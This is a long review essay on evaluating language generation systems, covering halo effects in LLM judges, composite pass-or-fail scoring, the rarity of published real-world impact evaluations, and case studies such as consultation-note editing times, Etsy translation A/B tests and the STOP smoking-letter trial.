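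One change made a summary contradict its source. The original said that Brian prefers other brands to Apple, and the altered version, which is just as fluent, said he thinks Apple is the best. On average, changes of this kind lowered the contradiction score GPT-3.5 gave by 3.68 points, but they also lowered the fluency score by 2.80. Spelling mistakes lowered the contradiction score by 1.22 points. GPT-4 detected the intended faults better but was even more prone to changing unrelated scores.

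Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion produced slight and unstable improvements. When Hu and colleagues removed the criterion's definition, the models still reacted to grammar and contradictions, which suggests that they apply a general standard of quality to whatever criterion they are given.

Later studies have used newer models, but not all of these studies can distinguish a halo effect from a real correlation between criteria. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o and found that the model's scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly reflected one common factor. This could be a halo effect, or the more correct answers may also have been more complete and better written.

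Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove the real correlation between criteria. Twelve LLM judges scored school essays on several criteria, and a statistical model then accounted for each essay's quality and each judge's strictness. Any remaining correlation between a judge's scores counted as halo. On two sets of English essays, the median halo for the LLM judges was 0.19 and 0.37. The two trained human raters had halo of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. No LLM judge had more halo than the human rater with more halo of the two.

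This does not settle whether LLM judges are better than people at judging criteria separately, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for the LLMs and the people, had the opposite result. The human raters' halo also depended heavily on how it was calculated, ranging from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people.

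More usefully, the study found that when six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate request instead of all at once, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Separate scoring works for an LLM judge because it starts afresh with every request. It is harder with people, who remember the essay, unless each person judges only one criterion.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also ran three recent LLM judges both ways. With one request per criterion, the cost rose by a much smaller factor than the number of requests. Their main conclusions about how LLM judges compare with cheaper classifiers were the same either way. They did not measure halo, so it remains unclear whether reducing it also makes the verdicts more accurate. They ran the judges in *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework that scores criteria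 separately by default. One reason for this default is that it lets researchers see which criteria are unreliable and developers see which ones their system fails.

### Objections to one pass-or-fail score

Program B's developers can't work out what to fix from a pass rate of 40%. They need to know that its notes fail equally often on readability, accuracy and completeness. Researchers can show this by reporting how many items fail at each step, but some later users of the attribution protocol kept only the final verdict. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) scored an answer 1 if at least two of its three judges found that the source supported it and 0 otherwise, so an answer that nobody could understand got the same score as one that its source contradicted. The first question in the Meena test has a similar problem, since "does not make sense"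 covers both gibberish and a clear sentence with a factual error.

Even when every step is reported, early stopping can hide faults. If a note fails on readability, nobody checks its accuracy, so the developers may fix the prose and then find that the facts were wrong too. Stopping hides nothing when the next criterion has no meaning for a failed item. In other cases, researchers can have doctors answer all the questions for a random tenth of the notes that fail. For Program B, early stopping skips 60 of the 300 possible judgements, so this check would restore only about six.

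The order of the criteria can seem arbitrary as well. If each verdict would be the same in any position, the order doesn't affect the final score, because a note that fails any criterion fails overall. But it does affect which failure is recorded. A note that is both unreadable and inaccurate counts as a readability failure if readability is judged first, and as an accuracy failure if accuracy is judged first.

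The order of the questions can also influence the verdicts. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall ratings of an answer were more closely related to specific errors if they had just checked the answer for those errors. Judges paid a fixed amount per item also have a reason to fail an item at the first question and move on. Using different people for each step would avoid both problems but require more reading.

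Thresholds are harder to defend because the choice of pass mark can change which program looks better. Suppose one program's notes all score 3 out of 5 for accuracy, while half of another's score 5 and half score 2. If the pass mark is 3, all of the first program's notes pass and half of the second's do. If it is 4, none of the first program's notes pass, but half of the second's still do.

A strict judge makes a threshold even less reliable. In Sunkavalli's study, where the pass mark was 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on those of one inexpensive LLM judge. Adjusting the judge's scores using 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the study's 12 judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

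If a question has a natural yes-or-no answer, such as whether the source supports every statement, evaluators don't have to choose a point on a scale. However, requiring support for every statement penalises longer outputs. If each statement has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an output with five statements passes 90% of the time and one with 30 statements only 55%. A program could raise its pass rate by leaving out information, so an evaluation that requires complete support also needs a criterion for completeness.

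A strict composite score also accumulates judges' mistakes. If a doctor judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time, a faultless note will pass all three steps only 86% of the time. A majority vote of three doctors at each step raises this to 98% if their errors are independent. But assertive wording can mislead all three in the same way, and LLM judges from different companies also make similar mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts on one classifier's most confident errors repeated those errors, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

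The first step needs particular care because an item that wrongly fails there never reaches the others. When Rashkin and colleagues compared their judges with two experts on 50 news summaries, agreement was no better than chance on whether a summary was understandable (alpha −0.04), but much higher on whether the source supported it (0.61). The judges were more lenient than the experts on the first question. The researchers accepted this because the question was only meant to filter out summaries that nobody could check.

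## How often is a system's effect on a real task measured?

In the 2023 scoping review, 12% of papers with a human evaluation tested how well a system served a wider task, and that figure includes laboratory tests. In Reiter's survey of the field's archive, only about one paper in a thousand reported what a system changed once people were relying on it for their work. Reviews of education and medicine give higher figures, but most count something easier to achieve than a measured effect.

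### Reiter's survey of NLP papers

Reiter counted a paper only if it gave numbers for how a deployed system performed on key performance indicators, the figures an organisation uses to judge its work, such as sales or the minutes a doctor spends on each note. Reiter excluded papers that only described how a company installed its system, and papers that reported users' opinions without numbers.

The survey began with the industry track of EMNLP 2024, the conference's track for real applications. Reiter read all 122 abstracts, and the full paper wherever an abstract suggested an impact evaluation. Ten papers (8%) gave impact data, but only three of them had at least half a page on the evaluation and a table or figure from it. Ten is a minimum, because this method misses any paper that mentions its impact evaluation only in the body.

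Reiter then turned to the whole ACL Anthology, which held 105,850 papers in March 2025. The search covered titles and abstracts and used five terms: "deployed", "A/B test", "clinical trial", "before-and-after evaluation" and "pre-post evaluation". It returned 537 papers, of which 41 contained impact data. Four of the ten industry-track papers used none of the five terms, and adding them brought the total to 45:

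| Type of study | Papers | Described in moderate detail |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | 37 | 10 |
| Observational study | 6 | 3 |
| Clinical trial | 1 | 1 |
| Before-and-after study | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 14 |

In an A/B test, a website shows each visitor one of two versions at random, and researchers compare what the two groups do. An observational study has no comparison group and records results among the system's users. The one clinical trial, Reiter's own from 2001, tested computer-written letters urging smokers to quit.

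Industry tracks published 32 of the 45 papers (71%). Another seven appeared elsewhere in the main conferences' proceedings, six in other venues (mostly workshops), and none in a journal.

Even among these 45 papers, some do not show that a system helped anyone with a task. Companies run A/B tests on outcomes that matter to them, which may not matter to users. In *Examples of evaluating real-world impact*, Reiter calls one of the better-described tests fairly representative. In that test, a program for selecting bids in search advertising raised revenue by 1%. This result shows an effect on the business, but not whether users found what they were searching for.

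### From 45 papers to one in a thousand

The 45 papers make up 0.04% of the Anthology. The search clearly missed some papers, so Reiter's best estimate of the true share is higher, at 0.1%, with a likely range of 0.05% to 0.2%.

The industry track gives a rough idea of how many impact papers the search missed. Reiter found ten there by reading, and the search terms matched six of them. If the terms also matched 60% of impact papers everywhere else, the 41 papers they found would represent about 68, or 0.065% of the archive. Raising the estimate to 0.1% takes some judgement. It assumes that the search found about 39% of the papers it should have, and the upper limit of 0.2% assumes about 19%.

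I think there are good grounds for assuming less than 60%.

Ten papers is a small sample. The Wilson interval for six out of ten runs from 31% to 83%, which would put the total between 49 and 131 papers. Reiter also chose the terms after reading those ten papers, because the terms matched them, so they probably work less well on other papers.

The 0.1% figure also averages over decades when few people used language systems. Of the 14 papers with a reasonably detailed impact study, 12 appeared in 2018 or later. EMNLP 2024 published around 3,000 papers, including workshops, and Reiter knew of 11 with impact data, or 0.37%. Part of that higher rate comes from closer reading, but the search terms alone would have found seven of the 11, or 0.23%, about six times the rate from the same search of the whole archive. EMNLP's industry track is unusually large, so its rate is not a fair estimate for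 every recent conference, but 0.1% probably understates current practice.

Published research certainly understates how often anyone measures impact. Reiter's follow-up, *More on evaluating impact*, mentions several people from companies who run such evaluations but cannot publish them because their employers treat the results as confidential.

### Why the 2023 review found 12%

A reader who meets both figures might think that one of them must be badly wrong. They answer different questions:

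| | Bojic and colleagues | Reiter |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Performance on a wider task, in a laboratory or in use | Measured outcomes of a deployed system |
| Out of | 173 papers with a human evaluation | 105,850 papers of every kind |
| Search | "Human evaluation", five venues, 2019 to April 2023 | Five terms in titles and abstracts, whole archive |
| Share | 12% | 0.04% found, about 0.1% estimated |

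The difference in denominators is the easiest to adjust for. In the sample that Ruan and colleagues collected, about 21% of conference papers mentioned human evaluation. If 12% of those measured a system's effect on a task, that would be about 2.4% of all papers, and the gap between the two reviews would shrink from a factor of about 120 to about 24.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the definitions. A timed test on staged consultations is extrinsic, but Reiter would not count it, and the 2023 review may have applied its own broader definition loosely.

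The searches also differ, and they may have found almost entirely separate sets of papers. A company that runs an A/B test doesn't ask its visitors to judge anything, so its paper may never use the phrase "human evaluation". The abstract of a laboratory study with doctors need not include the word "deployed". The two estimates don't contradict each other. Taken at face value, they imply that among 10,000 papers, about 240 include an extrinsic evaluation and about ten measure impact.

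Looser standards produce much higher shares. *Mind the Gap between the Application Track and the Real World* (Ganesh, Cao and colleagues, 2023) examined papers from the application tracks of two major conferences from 2020. According to a summary in *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* (2025), slightly more than half of the papers had an evaluation that reflected realistic conditions of use. But a test can be realistic without measuring any effect. For example, a program that summarises recordings from a noisy clinic might be scored for accuracy without any doctor reading the summaries.

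Personalisation is a useful test case because users are best placed to judge whether an answer suits them. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reviewed 31 personalisation papers from ACL 2025. In 17 of them the main data came from real users, but only two of the 31 (6%) ran a study in which real users supplied the inputs and gave feedback on the personalised outputs. One person labelled all the papers, though whether a study used real users in this way is less open to interpretation than most such judgements.

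Reiter also cites a 2025 survey by Burden and colleagues that sorted 125 papers on evaluation into six approaches and found that four of the papers concerned real-world impact. One of the survey's authors later commented on Reiter's blog that one of the four had been retracted. Reiter warns against relying on this count because Burden and colleagues apparently chose their papers ad hoc.

### Education

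*Incentives Of EdTech* (Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) covers 204 papers from 2024 and 2025 on language technology for education, 160 from two specialist workshops and 44 from the main NLP conferences. Of these, 162 (79.4%) presented a system or model without deploying it to real users, and only 20 (9.8%) reported a real deployment.

The review gives 9.8% as the share of all papers in one place and of "system papers" in another. Twenty papers are 9.8% of all 204. Gaudeau and colleagues put surveys and dataset papers in a separate category, and if the 22 remaining papers all belong there, the share of system papers is 20 out of 182, or 11%. The difference hardly matters here.

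The count looks dependable. Three researchers first read the same 25 papers independently, and they agreed on deployment every time. They agreed only about half the time on the vaguer question of who stood to benefit from the research without the paper mentioning it.

A system can be deployed without anyone measuring its effect. A school could use an essay-marking program for a year without checking whether its pupils wrote better or its teachers worked shorter hours. The 20 papers are therefore best read as an upper limit on how many measured an effect in real use. A larger group of 32 other papers listed integration into real systems as future work.

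A second review covers a narrower subject over a longer period. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, Eicher and da Silva (2026) collected 421 studies of programs that analyse students' written comments on teaching. In 258 studies (61.3%), the researchers at least demonstrated an output. In 49 (11.6%), they had the intended users evaluate the output or went further, for instance by deploying the program or measuring a change in teaching. At most 49 studies can therefore have measured an effect, and a study could be counted among them if it only collected a teacher's opinion of a summary.

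Eicher and da Silva used language models for much of the screening and coding, and people checked samples and reviewed disagreements. Some of the 421 studies are probably in the wrong group, but only a great many errors could produce a drop of almost 50 percentage points.

### Medicine

Reviews of research on language models in medicine often report how many studies used data from real patients, rather than how many tested a model in a trial, as doctors expect before they adopt a new drug.

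*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The others used material such as exam questions, invented cases and questions written by experts. The most common task was testing the model's medical knowledge, which 44.5% of the studies did. Only four studies looked at note-taking, although several American health systems had already begun to use language models for it.

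A larger review now covers the period up to September 2025. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, used language models to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies:

| Basis of the study | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
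| Prospective randomised trials (included in the row above) | 19 | 0.4% |

The share with real patient data is more than four times what Bedi and colleagues found. Some of the increase may reflect progress, since more than half of the period came after their search ended or shortly before.

Chen and colleagues' review covers 19 more months, during which the field grew quickly. But the two teams searched separately and may have defined "real" data differently, so the figures are weak evidence of a trend.

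Testing a model on real patient data also reveals little about whether it helped anyone. A researcher can run a model on 500 old records, score its answers against the recorded diagnoses and never show them to a doctor. Such a study would count as one of the 1,048 studies, though it is an intrinsic evaluation with realistic inputs. Conversely, the chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues measured what people did with a system's help, but its participants worked from written scenarios, so a review of this kind would presumably classify it as simulation.

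The 19 randomised trials come closest to what Reiter has in mind. More studies than these probably measured an effect on real care, because a before-and-after study can do so without randomising anyone. The true number must be between 19 and 1,048. Chen and colleagues conclude that rigorous, patient-centred evidence remains scarce.

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 studies in which people evaluated a model. Some teams tested models in live clinical settings, but researchers who assessed usefulness typically had evaluators rate it on a scale or with a standard questionnaire, much as text-generation researchers do. Most studies had 20 or fewer evaluators and 100 or fewer outputs. Studies of decision support for clinicians, where mistakes could do the most harm, had a median of two evaluators.

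*Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a scoping review that also covers 142 studies, sorts them by method. Researchers used exam questions in 53 studies, asked medical professionals to assess the answers in 80, and did both in the other nine. No category covers studies that measured what a doctor or patient did with the model's help, so either the sample included no such studies or the reviewers' scheme had no place for them.

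Some studies do measure this effect, including experiments on clinicians working with language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, and recommend trials at several hospitals within doctors' normal work. Coverage is also uneven. Reiter describes a scoping review of language technology in cancer care, by the doctoral student Mengxuan Sun, that included medical journals but found nothing close to an impact evaluation.

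### Which papers should the count include?

Reiter's complaint about missing impact evaluations applies only to papers that propose systems for real use, and Reiter expects only some of those to include one. A paper on linguistic theory or on how people process sentences has no system to test in use, and an early idea may not be ready for such a test. Medical researchers likewise run trials to guide decisions about treatment, and don't demand them of theoretical work.

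The archive's total of 105,850 papers is a poor denominator for judging researchers' conduct because it includes every paper on grammar and every position paper. The industry track is a better one, and the share there was 8%, but that track leaves out university researchers who propose practical systems in main-conference papers.

In *How Good Is NLP?*, Jin, Chauhan and colleagues (2021) sorted 570 long papers from ACL 2020 into four stages by how close they were to use. For the consultation program, the first stage might be a theory of how conversations are structured, and the second a tool that picks out the names of drugs. The third would be a working summariser that nobody has yet turned into a product, and the fourth the product that a clinic installs. It would be reasonable to ask for laboratory tests with doctors at the third stage and impact evaluation at the fourth.

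Reviewers would still have to check which systems people use. Fact-checking was one of the leading topics in the fourth stage, but a paper about a fact-checking program may be included there because of its subject even if no one has ever used the program.

Counting papers may also be the wrong way to measure how often impact is evaluated. Suppose researchers publish 200 papers on computer-generated consultation notes. Of these, 190 improve components or compare prototypes, and the other ten each describe a different program that clinics use. Three of the ten report good trials, and the three programs tested produce 80% of all computer-generated notes. The share with an impact evaluation is then 1.5% of papers, 30% of programs in use, or 80% of notes. A clinic choosing a program would care most about the last two figures, and the first could fall simply because researchers published more papers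 on components.

None of the reviews above starts from a list of systems in use, and such a list would be hard to compile when companies keep their results confidential. A low share of papers measuring effects on real tasks is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it appears. Stronger evidence would be a widely used kind of system for which nobody has published such measurements.

Most of the 14 better-described studies in Reiter's survey concern commercial services such as online shopping, advertising and customer support. Two concern health, and none law or education. Since then, a randomised trial of language models in tutoring has appeared at ACL. Reiter welcomed it in reply to a reader, but had a reservation about treating a p-value of 0.087 as significant, when the usual threshold is 0.05.

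## Do good ratings predict that a system will be useful?

If ratings show which systems will help people, researchers lose little by rarely testing systems on real tasks. Only a few studies can test whether ratings do this, and some of those used automatic measures instead of human judges. Ratings matched usefulness most clearly in two cases, where judges looked for faults that would waste users' time or money. In several other cases, systems that did well on one measure made little or no difference to the outcome that mattered.

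Ratings might predict which of two systems is more useful, or whether either one is better than what people already do. Doctors may correctly judge that one program writes better notes than another, even if correcting a note from either program takes longer than writing one by hand.

### When judgements matched the outcome

The closest match between judged quality and a practical result comes from research on consultation notes. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had five general practitioners listen to 57 mock consultations and correct five notes for each, four generated by computer and one written by the doctor in the consultation. Software timed the corrections, and the general practitioners then listed every incorrect statement and omission.

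On average, a generated note took 136 seconds to read and correct and a human one took 97 seconds. The generated notes also had more incorrect statements (3.9 against 1.3) and more omissions (6.6 against 3.9). Across all the notes, these counts were related to editing time as follows:

| What the researchers counted | Correlation with editing time | Chance of picking the quicker of two notes |
|---|---|---|
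| Incorrect statements | 0.54 | 68% |
| Omissions | 0.77 | 78% |
| Both | 0.80 | 80% |
| Sentences in the note | 0.38 | 62% |

The last column converts each correlation r into the chance that, of two notes picked at random, the one with the lower count is also quicker to correct. The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes both measures follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

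Omissions predicted how long doctors spent editing much better than incorrect statements did, perhaps because typing a missing fact takes longer than deleting a false one. Ratings of accuracy alone would have missed most of what slowed the doctors down.

The correlation of 0.80 probably overstates how well error counts predict editing time. The doctors copied the errors from their own tracked changes, so the count is partly a record of the edits that the software had just timed. Error counts from judges who only read the notes would probably predict editing time less well. Automatic metrics did worse still. When the researchers scored each note against the one written by the consulting doctor, only three metrics predicted editing time better than the number of sentences in the note, and BLEU was not one of them.

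Editing time doesn't measure how serious an error is. Changing "ibuprofen" to "penicillin" in a list of allergies takes a few seconds, but leaving the mistake in could kill someone. So the researchers also had the doctors mark as critical any error that could lead to legal liability.

The second case comes from Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. Its general-purpose translation system translated "clutch", which on Etsy nearly always means a handbag, as the car part. Russell and Gillespie (2016), in *Measuring the behavioral impact of machine translation quality improvements with A/B testing*, trained three custom systems to translate from English into French. They then asked bilingual crowdworkers to compare each one with the general-purpose system:

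| | Gain in BLEU | Preferred the custom system | Preferred the general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 9.8 | 34% | 29% |
| System 2 | 12.0 | 25% | 31% |
| System 3 | 8.5 | 36% | 27% |

The remaining answers were that neither translation was better. Crowdworkers preferred only System 3 by a statistically significant margin, though it had the smallest gain in BLEU. Russell and Gillespie suspect that the other two systems had learned to imitate poor translations in the training data, which was also the source of the test sentences.

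Etsy then tested System 3 on 88,106 visitors over 66 days, with a random half seeing its translations and the rest seeing the general system's. The share of visits that led to a purchase was 8.7% higher in relative terms with System 3 (95% interval 2.6% to 14.8%). For example, if 20 in every 1,000 visits led to a purchase with the general system, about 22 would with System 3. Visitors who saw System 3's translations also looked at more pages and put items in their baskets more often.

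The crowdworkers' preference therefore matched the direction of the result with shoppers. But Etsy never tested Systems 1 and 2 on shoppers, so nobody knows whether the crowdworkers were also right to see no improvement in them.

### When researchers measure the wrong quality

*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008) compared the two kinds of measure on 15 systems. Each system had to describe a piece of furniture or a person so that a reader could pick out the right one from several similar ones. For a chair, it might choose the attributes "large" and "red".

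In the main experiment, 30 people made 2,250 attempts to identify the right picture. Each time, they read a description, called up the pictures when they were ready and clicked on one. The researchers compared reading time, identification time and errors with nine automatic measures, eight of which scored how closely a system's output resembled what a person had produced for the same picture.

None of the eight measures predicted better performance. BLEU, for example, had a correlation of 0.04 with identification time. NIST, a related metric, correlated with reading time (0.54), but in the wrong direction, as more humanlike descriptions took longer to read. The ninth measure was minimality, or how often a system used the fewest attributes that would identify the target. Researchers often name minimality as a goal, but it correlated with slower identification (0.56).

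Each of these correlations depends on a single unusual system. Recalculating them from the published scores without that system reduces the first to about zero and the second to about 0.2.

Belz and Gatt call their result unambiguous, which is too strong for a comparison of 15 systems. With so few, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The systems also differed little in usefulness. Every system's descriptions fitted only the target, and people made between 2 and 11 mistakes in 150 attempts per system, a spread that chance could explain. The study is good evidence against assuming that humanlike text is useful. It can't show whether human ratings would have predicted usefulness better, because the researchers did not collect any.

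A later evaluation of similar systems did use human ratings, but they could not distinguish advanced neural models from a simple rule-based system. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024), in *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, argue that relying on ratings alone may explain this result, and propose giving the judges a task. Someone may rate two clear descriptions equally even if one takes half a second longer to use. The systems may also have been equally good.

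### Letters that smokers kept but did not act on

*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) tested whether a personalised letter works better than a standard one. In the study, 2,553 smokers from six general practices in Aberdeen filled in a questionnaire about their habits and their reasons for smoking. The researchers then randomly assigned them to receive a letter that a program called STOP had tailored to their answers, a standard letter, or only a note of thanks.

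After six months, the researchers asked who had stopped smoking and confirmed the answers with saliva tests. They also asked whether people remembered and had kept a letter about stopping:

| | Tailored letter | Standard letter | Note of thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as having stopped | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| Remembered a letter | 64% | 46% | 21% |
| Kept the letter | 29% | 19% | |

The tailored letters did not help more people to stop, although the researchers would have judged tailoring a success if they had measured only what people remembered or kept. Memory is a poor measure in any case, since a fifth of the third group remembered a letter that nobody had sent them. The proportion who stopped was 0.9 percentage points higher with the standard letter. The 95% interval runs from about 2.7 points in favour of the standard letter to 1.0 point in favour of tailoring, so tailoring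 may still have a small benefit.

One set of ratings in STOP matched the outcome, although the study is sometimes presented as a case where ratings and outcomes diverged. Smokers who received the tailored letter found it no more useful or relevant than others found the standard one. The signs of attention were misleading.

*Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, by Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, considers why tailoring failed. Smokers' most common complaint about the letters' content was that it gave too little practical advice on how to stop. STOP followed a well-established theory in which people pass through stages of readiness to change, so it included such advice in only about a third of the tailored letters, while every standard letter had it. An expert rating how well the letters followed the theory would have approved of leaving the advice out.

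But the trial can't show that this was the cause. A letter from the doctor may have the same effect whatever its content, or useful tailoring may require far more knowledge of a person's life than a four-page questionnaire can provide. In a small pilot, a single mother said an earlier attempt to stop smoking had failed because of the stress of a child's tantrum. The letters may also have helped some groups, such as heavy smokers, that were too small for the trial to detect an effect. Among heavy smokers who did not stop, those who received a tailored letter were more likely to move closer to trying than those who received no advice.

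Users can also ignore output that would have helped them. In the medical chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues, many people left out a correct condition that the chatbot had named. A doctor rating the chatbot's suggestions would have given it credit for those cases.

### Better than what?

Studies that rate a system's output seldom also rate what users already have. For STOP, the existing alternative was a standard letter that cost almost nothing to produce. In a neonatal intensive care unit, it is a screen of graphs showing each baby's heart rate and other signals.

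The program BT-45 turned about 45 minutes of these signals, along with events such as changes to equipment settings, into a written summary. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (Portet, Gatt and colleagues, 2009) describes it as a prototype to support decisions, and reports a clinical experiment that compared decisions made using BT-45's summaries, summaries written by people, and graphs. The human summaries led to better decisions than the graphs, while BT-45's summaries led to decisions about as good as those made using the graphs.

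Text can therefore help staff decide, but BT-45's text was not yet good enough to improve on the graphs. Judges could have correctly rated it as clear and accurate and still learned nothing about whether the unit should install it, because that required comparing it with the graphs. The human summaries showed that the program had room to improve. Without them, its tie with the graphs might have suggested that text has no advantage.

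### From the laboratory to the clinic

Even a timed task can give too favourable a picture. In a pilot for the consultation study, Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021), in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing*, had three doctors listen to three mock consultations. The doctors wrote part of a note for each one, then corrected drafts of the same part from two programs. Averaging the published times gives:

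| | Writing a note | Correcting a draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 3 min 31 s | 1 min 23 s | 61% |
| Doctor B | 3 min 54 s | 3 min 37 s | 7% |
| Doctor C | 3 min 9 s | 1 min 41 s | 46% |

The overall saving was about 36%. Doctor B corrected the drafts thoroughly and saved almost nothing. The figures for Doctor C cover only two consultations, because in the third the doctor found a draft so frustrating that they gave up and pasted in the note already written by hand. Leaving that case out makes the programs look better than they were.

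The doctors also always wrote their own note before correcting a draft, so they already knew the case well. One worried that correcting takes more mental effort than writing, even when it takes less time.

In a study that Reiter summarises, Moramarco later tested a system of this kind in working clinics. The researchers measured how long 20 clinicians spent writing notes on real consultations, then introduced the system and measured their editing time over seven months. Editing was 9% faster than writing. In a check of 20 notes of each kind, the edited ones had slightly fewer mistakes.

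If a note takes three and a half minutes to write, a 9% saving is about 19 seconds. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day would save just under ten minutes. Reiter doubts that this would justify the system's cost.

The move from laboratory to clinic can't explain the whole drop from 36% to 9%, because the pilot had three doctors, covered only part of each note and may have used a different version of the system. The move may explain some of the drop, since clinicians in a real consultation can type their notes while the patient talks.

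Newer tools appear to save more time. Reiter cites a before-and-after study by Duggan and colleagues (2025) in which a tool for clinical documents cut writing time by 20%. Reiter suggests that Moramarco's saving may have been smaller because the tool used an older summarisation model, BART. The settings also differed, so the two results don't show how much of the improvement came from the technology. Neither study had a control group working over the same period, so the changes in clinicians' writing times could have had other causes, such as a different mix of patients.

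### Language models in software development

A large improvement in one step of a job can lead to a much smaller improvement for users. Writing code, for example, is only part of producing software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test them and fix what breaks.

Suppose coding is 40% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it four times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The total work falls to 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of what it was, so a team can release about 1.4 times as much software.

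If coding takes 40% of a team's time, eliminating that time would let the team release only about 1.7 times as much (1/0.6). Judges could therefore correctly rate an AI's code as excellent and still greatly overestimate its effect on what users receive.

A release is also only an intermediate outcome, because a program helps no one if nobody installs it. A program with few users may still be valuable to them.

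Asking users whether a system helps them would be easier than measuring outcomes, but users can be wrong. Reiter describes a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which experienced developers did some tasks with language models and others without. They were more productive without the models, but believed that the models had helped. The models also did very well on coding benchmarks, so neither user opinion nor benchmark scores matched the models' effect on productivity in this trial.

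That trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence about whether current tools speed developers up. It does show that people who use a system for their own work can be wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down. The smokers in Aberdeen judged more accurately, but they were rating a single letter and, unlike the developers, did not have to estimate how long a task would have taken without the system.

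### Are results from real use too noisy and too local?

Researchers have good reasons to prefer ratings to trials like STOP, which took 20 months, cost about £75,000 and still could not rule out a small benefit from tailoring. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in quitting from 3.5% to 4.5%, researchers would need about 6,000 smokers in each of two groups, which would cost about £360,000 at the trial's rate of roughly £30 per person. Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues, in *Extrinsic versus intrinsic evaluation of natural language generation for spoken dialogue systems*, also suggest that researchers rarely test one component of a system this way because such studies are expensive.

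However, much of the cost of STOP came from measuring whether people stopped smoking. Few people do so in any six months, so most participants provided little information about which letter worked better. By contrast, every corrected note provides a measurement of how long the correction took. Etsy needed tens of thousands of visitors, but they were already on its website.

Ratings also contain noise. In the larger study of mock consultations, Moramarco and colleagues measured agreement among the five doctors with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.54 for which notes took longer to correct, 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. All three are below 0.667, which Krippendorff considers the lowest acceptable value. The researchers nevertheless think editing times contain more noise than error counts, because editing times also reflect each doctor's style and because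 the automatic metrics predicted them less well.

The objection that results depend on the setting is harder to answer. Two earlier trials of computer-generated letters reported that 19% and 25% of smokers had stopped, several times the rates in Aberdeen. Lennox and colleagues point out that the Aberdeen participants had not volunteered for help. They also checked claims of success with saliva tests, and could confirm only 89 of 154. The lower rates may therefore reflect differences in the smokers and the tests, rather than worse letters from STOP. Comparing groups within one trial avoids this problem, but the result may still not apply to another town.

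A rating of the text leaves out the setting, which can affect how useful the system is. A system's notes may deserve the same accuracy score in two clinics but save time only in the one where doctors have been writing their notes after hours. A clinic needs to know about such differences before it buys a system. Reiter recommends measuring usefulness in many settings and combining the results, as medical researchers do with trials of a treatment.

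Outcomes alone are also a poor guide to what developers should fix. STOP's result, for example, had several possible explanations. The team also ran cheaper studies alongside the trial. When smokers and experts compared pairs of letters, for instance, their choices suggested that older people prefer a more formal style. Reiter and colleagues found these studies a worthwhile supplement to the trial, but most were too small to be conclusive, and none could show whether the letters helped anyone stop smoking.

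Researchers could save money by checking once whether a rating predicts the outcome, then relying on that rating for later versions of the system. For consultation notes, the number of omissions would be a good candidate. But researchers would have to repeat the check as systems improve. A doctor has to read even a perfect note before signing it, so once programs leave out very little, reading will take up most of the remaining time, and counting omissions will no longer show which program is faster to use.

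## What happened when one system was tested with the three gaps in mind?

After reviewing the research and finding the three gaps, Bojic and colleagues designed a framework to close them and tried it on a program that looks up facts about sleep for health coaches. The coaches rated both their questions and the program's answers, in a fixed order. The evaluation closed two of the gaps, at least for one system, but it did not measure whether the program helped anyone coach or sleep better.

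### The five steps

The framework of Bojic and colleagues has five steps:

1. Define the purpose of the system.
2. Decide how the criteria depend on each other, and arrange them in a sequence.
3. Have testers use the system for its purpose.
4. Have evaluators, who are independent of the testers, judge the inputs and the outputs.
5. Calculate the composite score.

The second step deals with dependencies between criteria. The split between testers and evaluators deals with the missing input ratings, because a tester who has typed a vague question knows what they meant, while an independent evaluator sees only the words.

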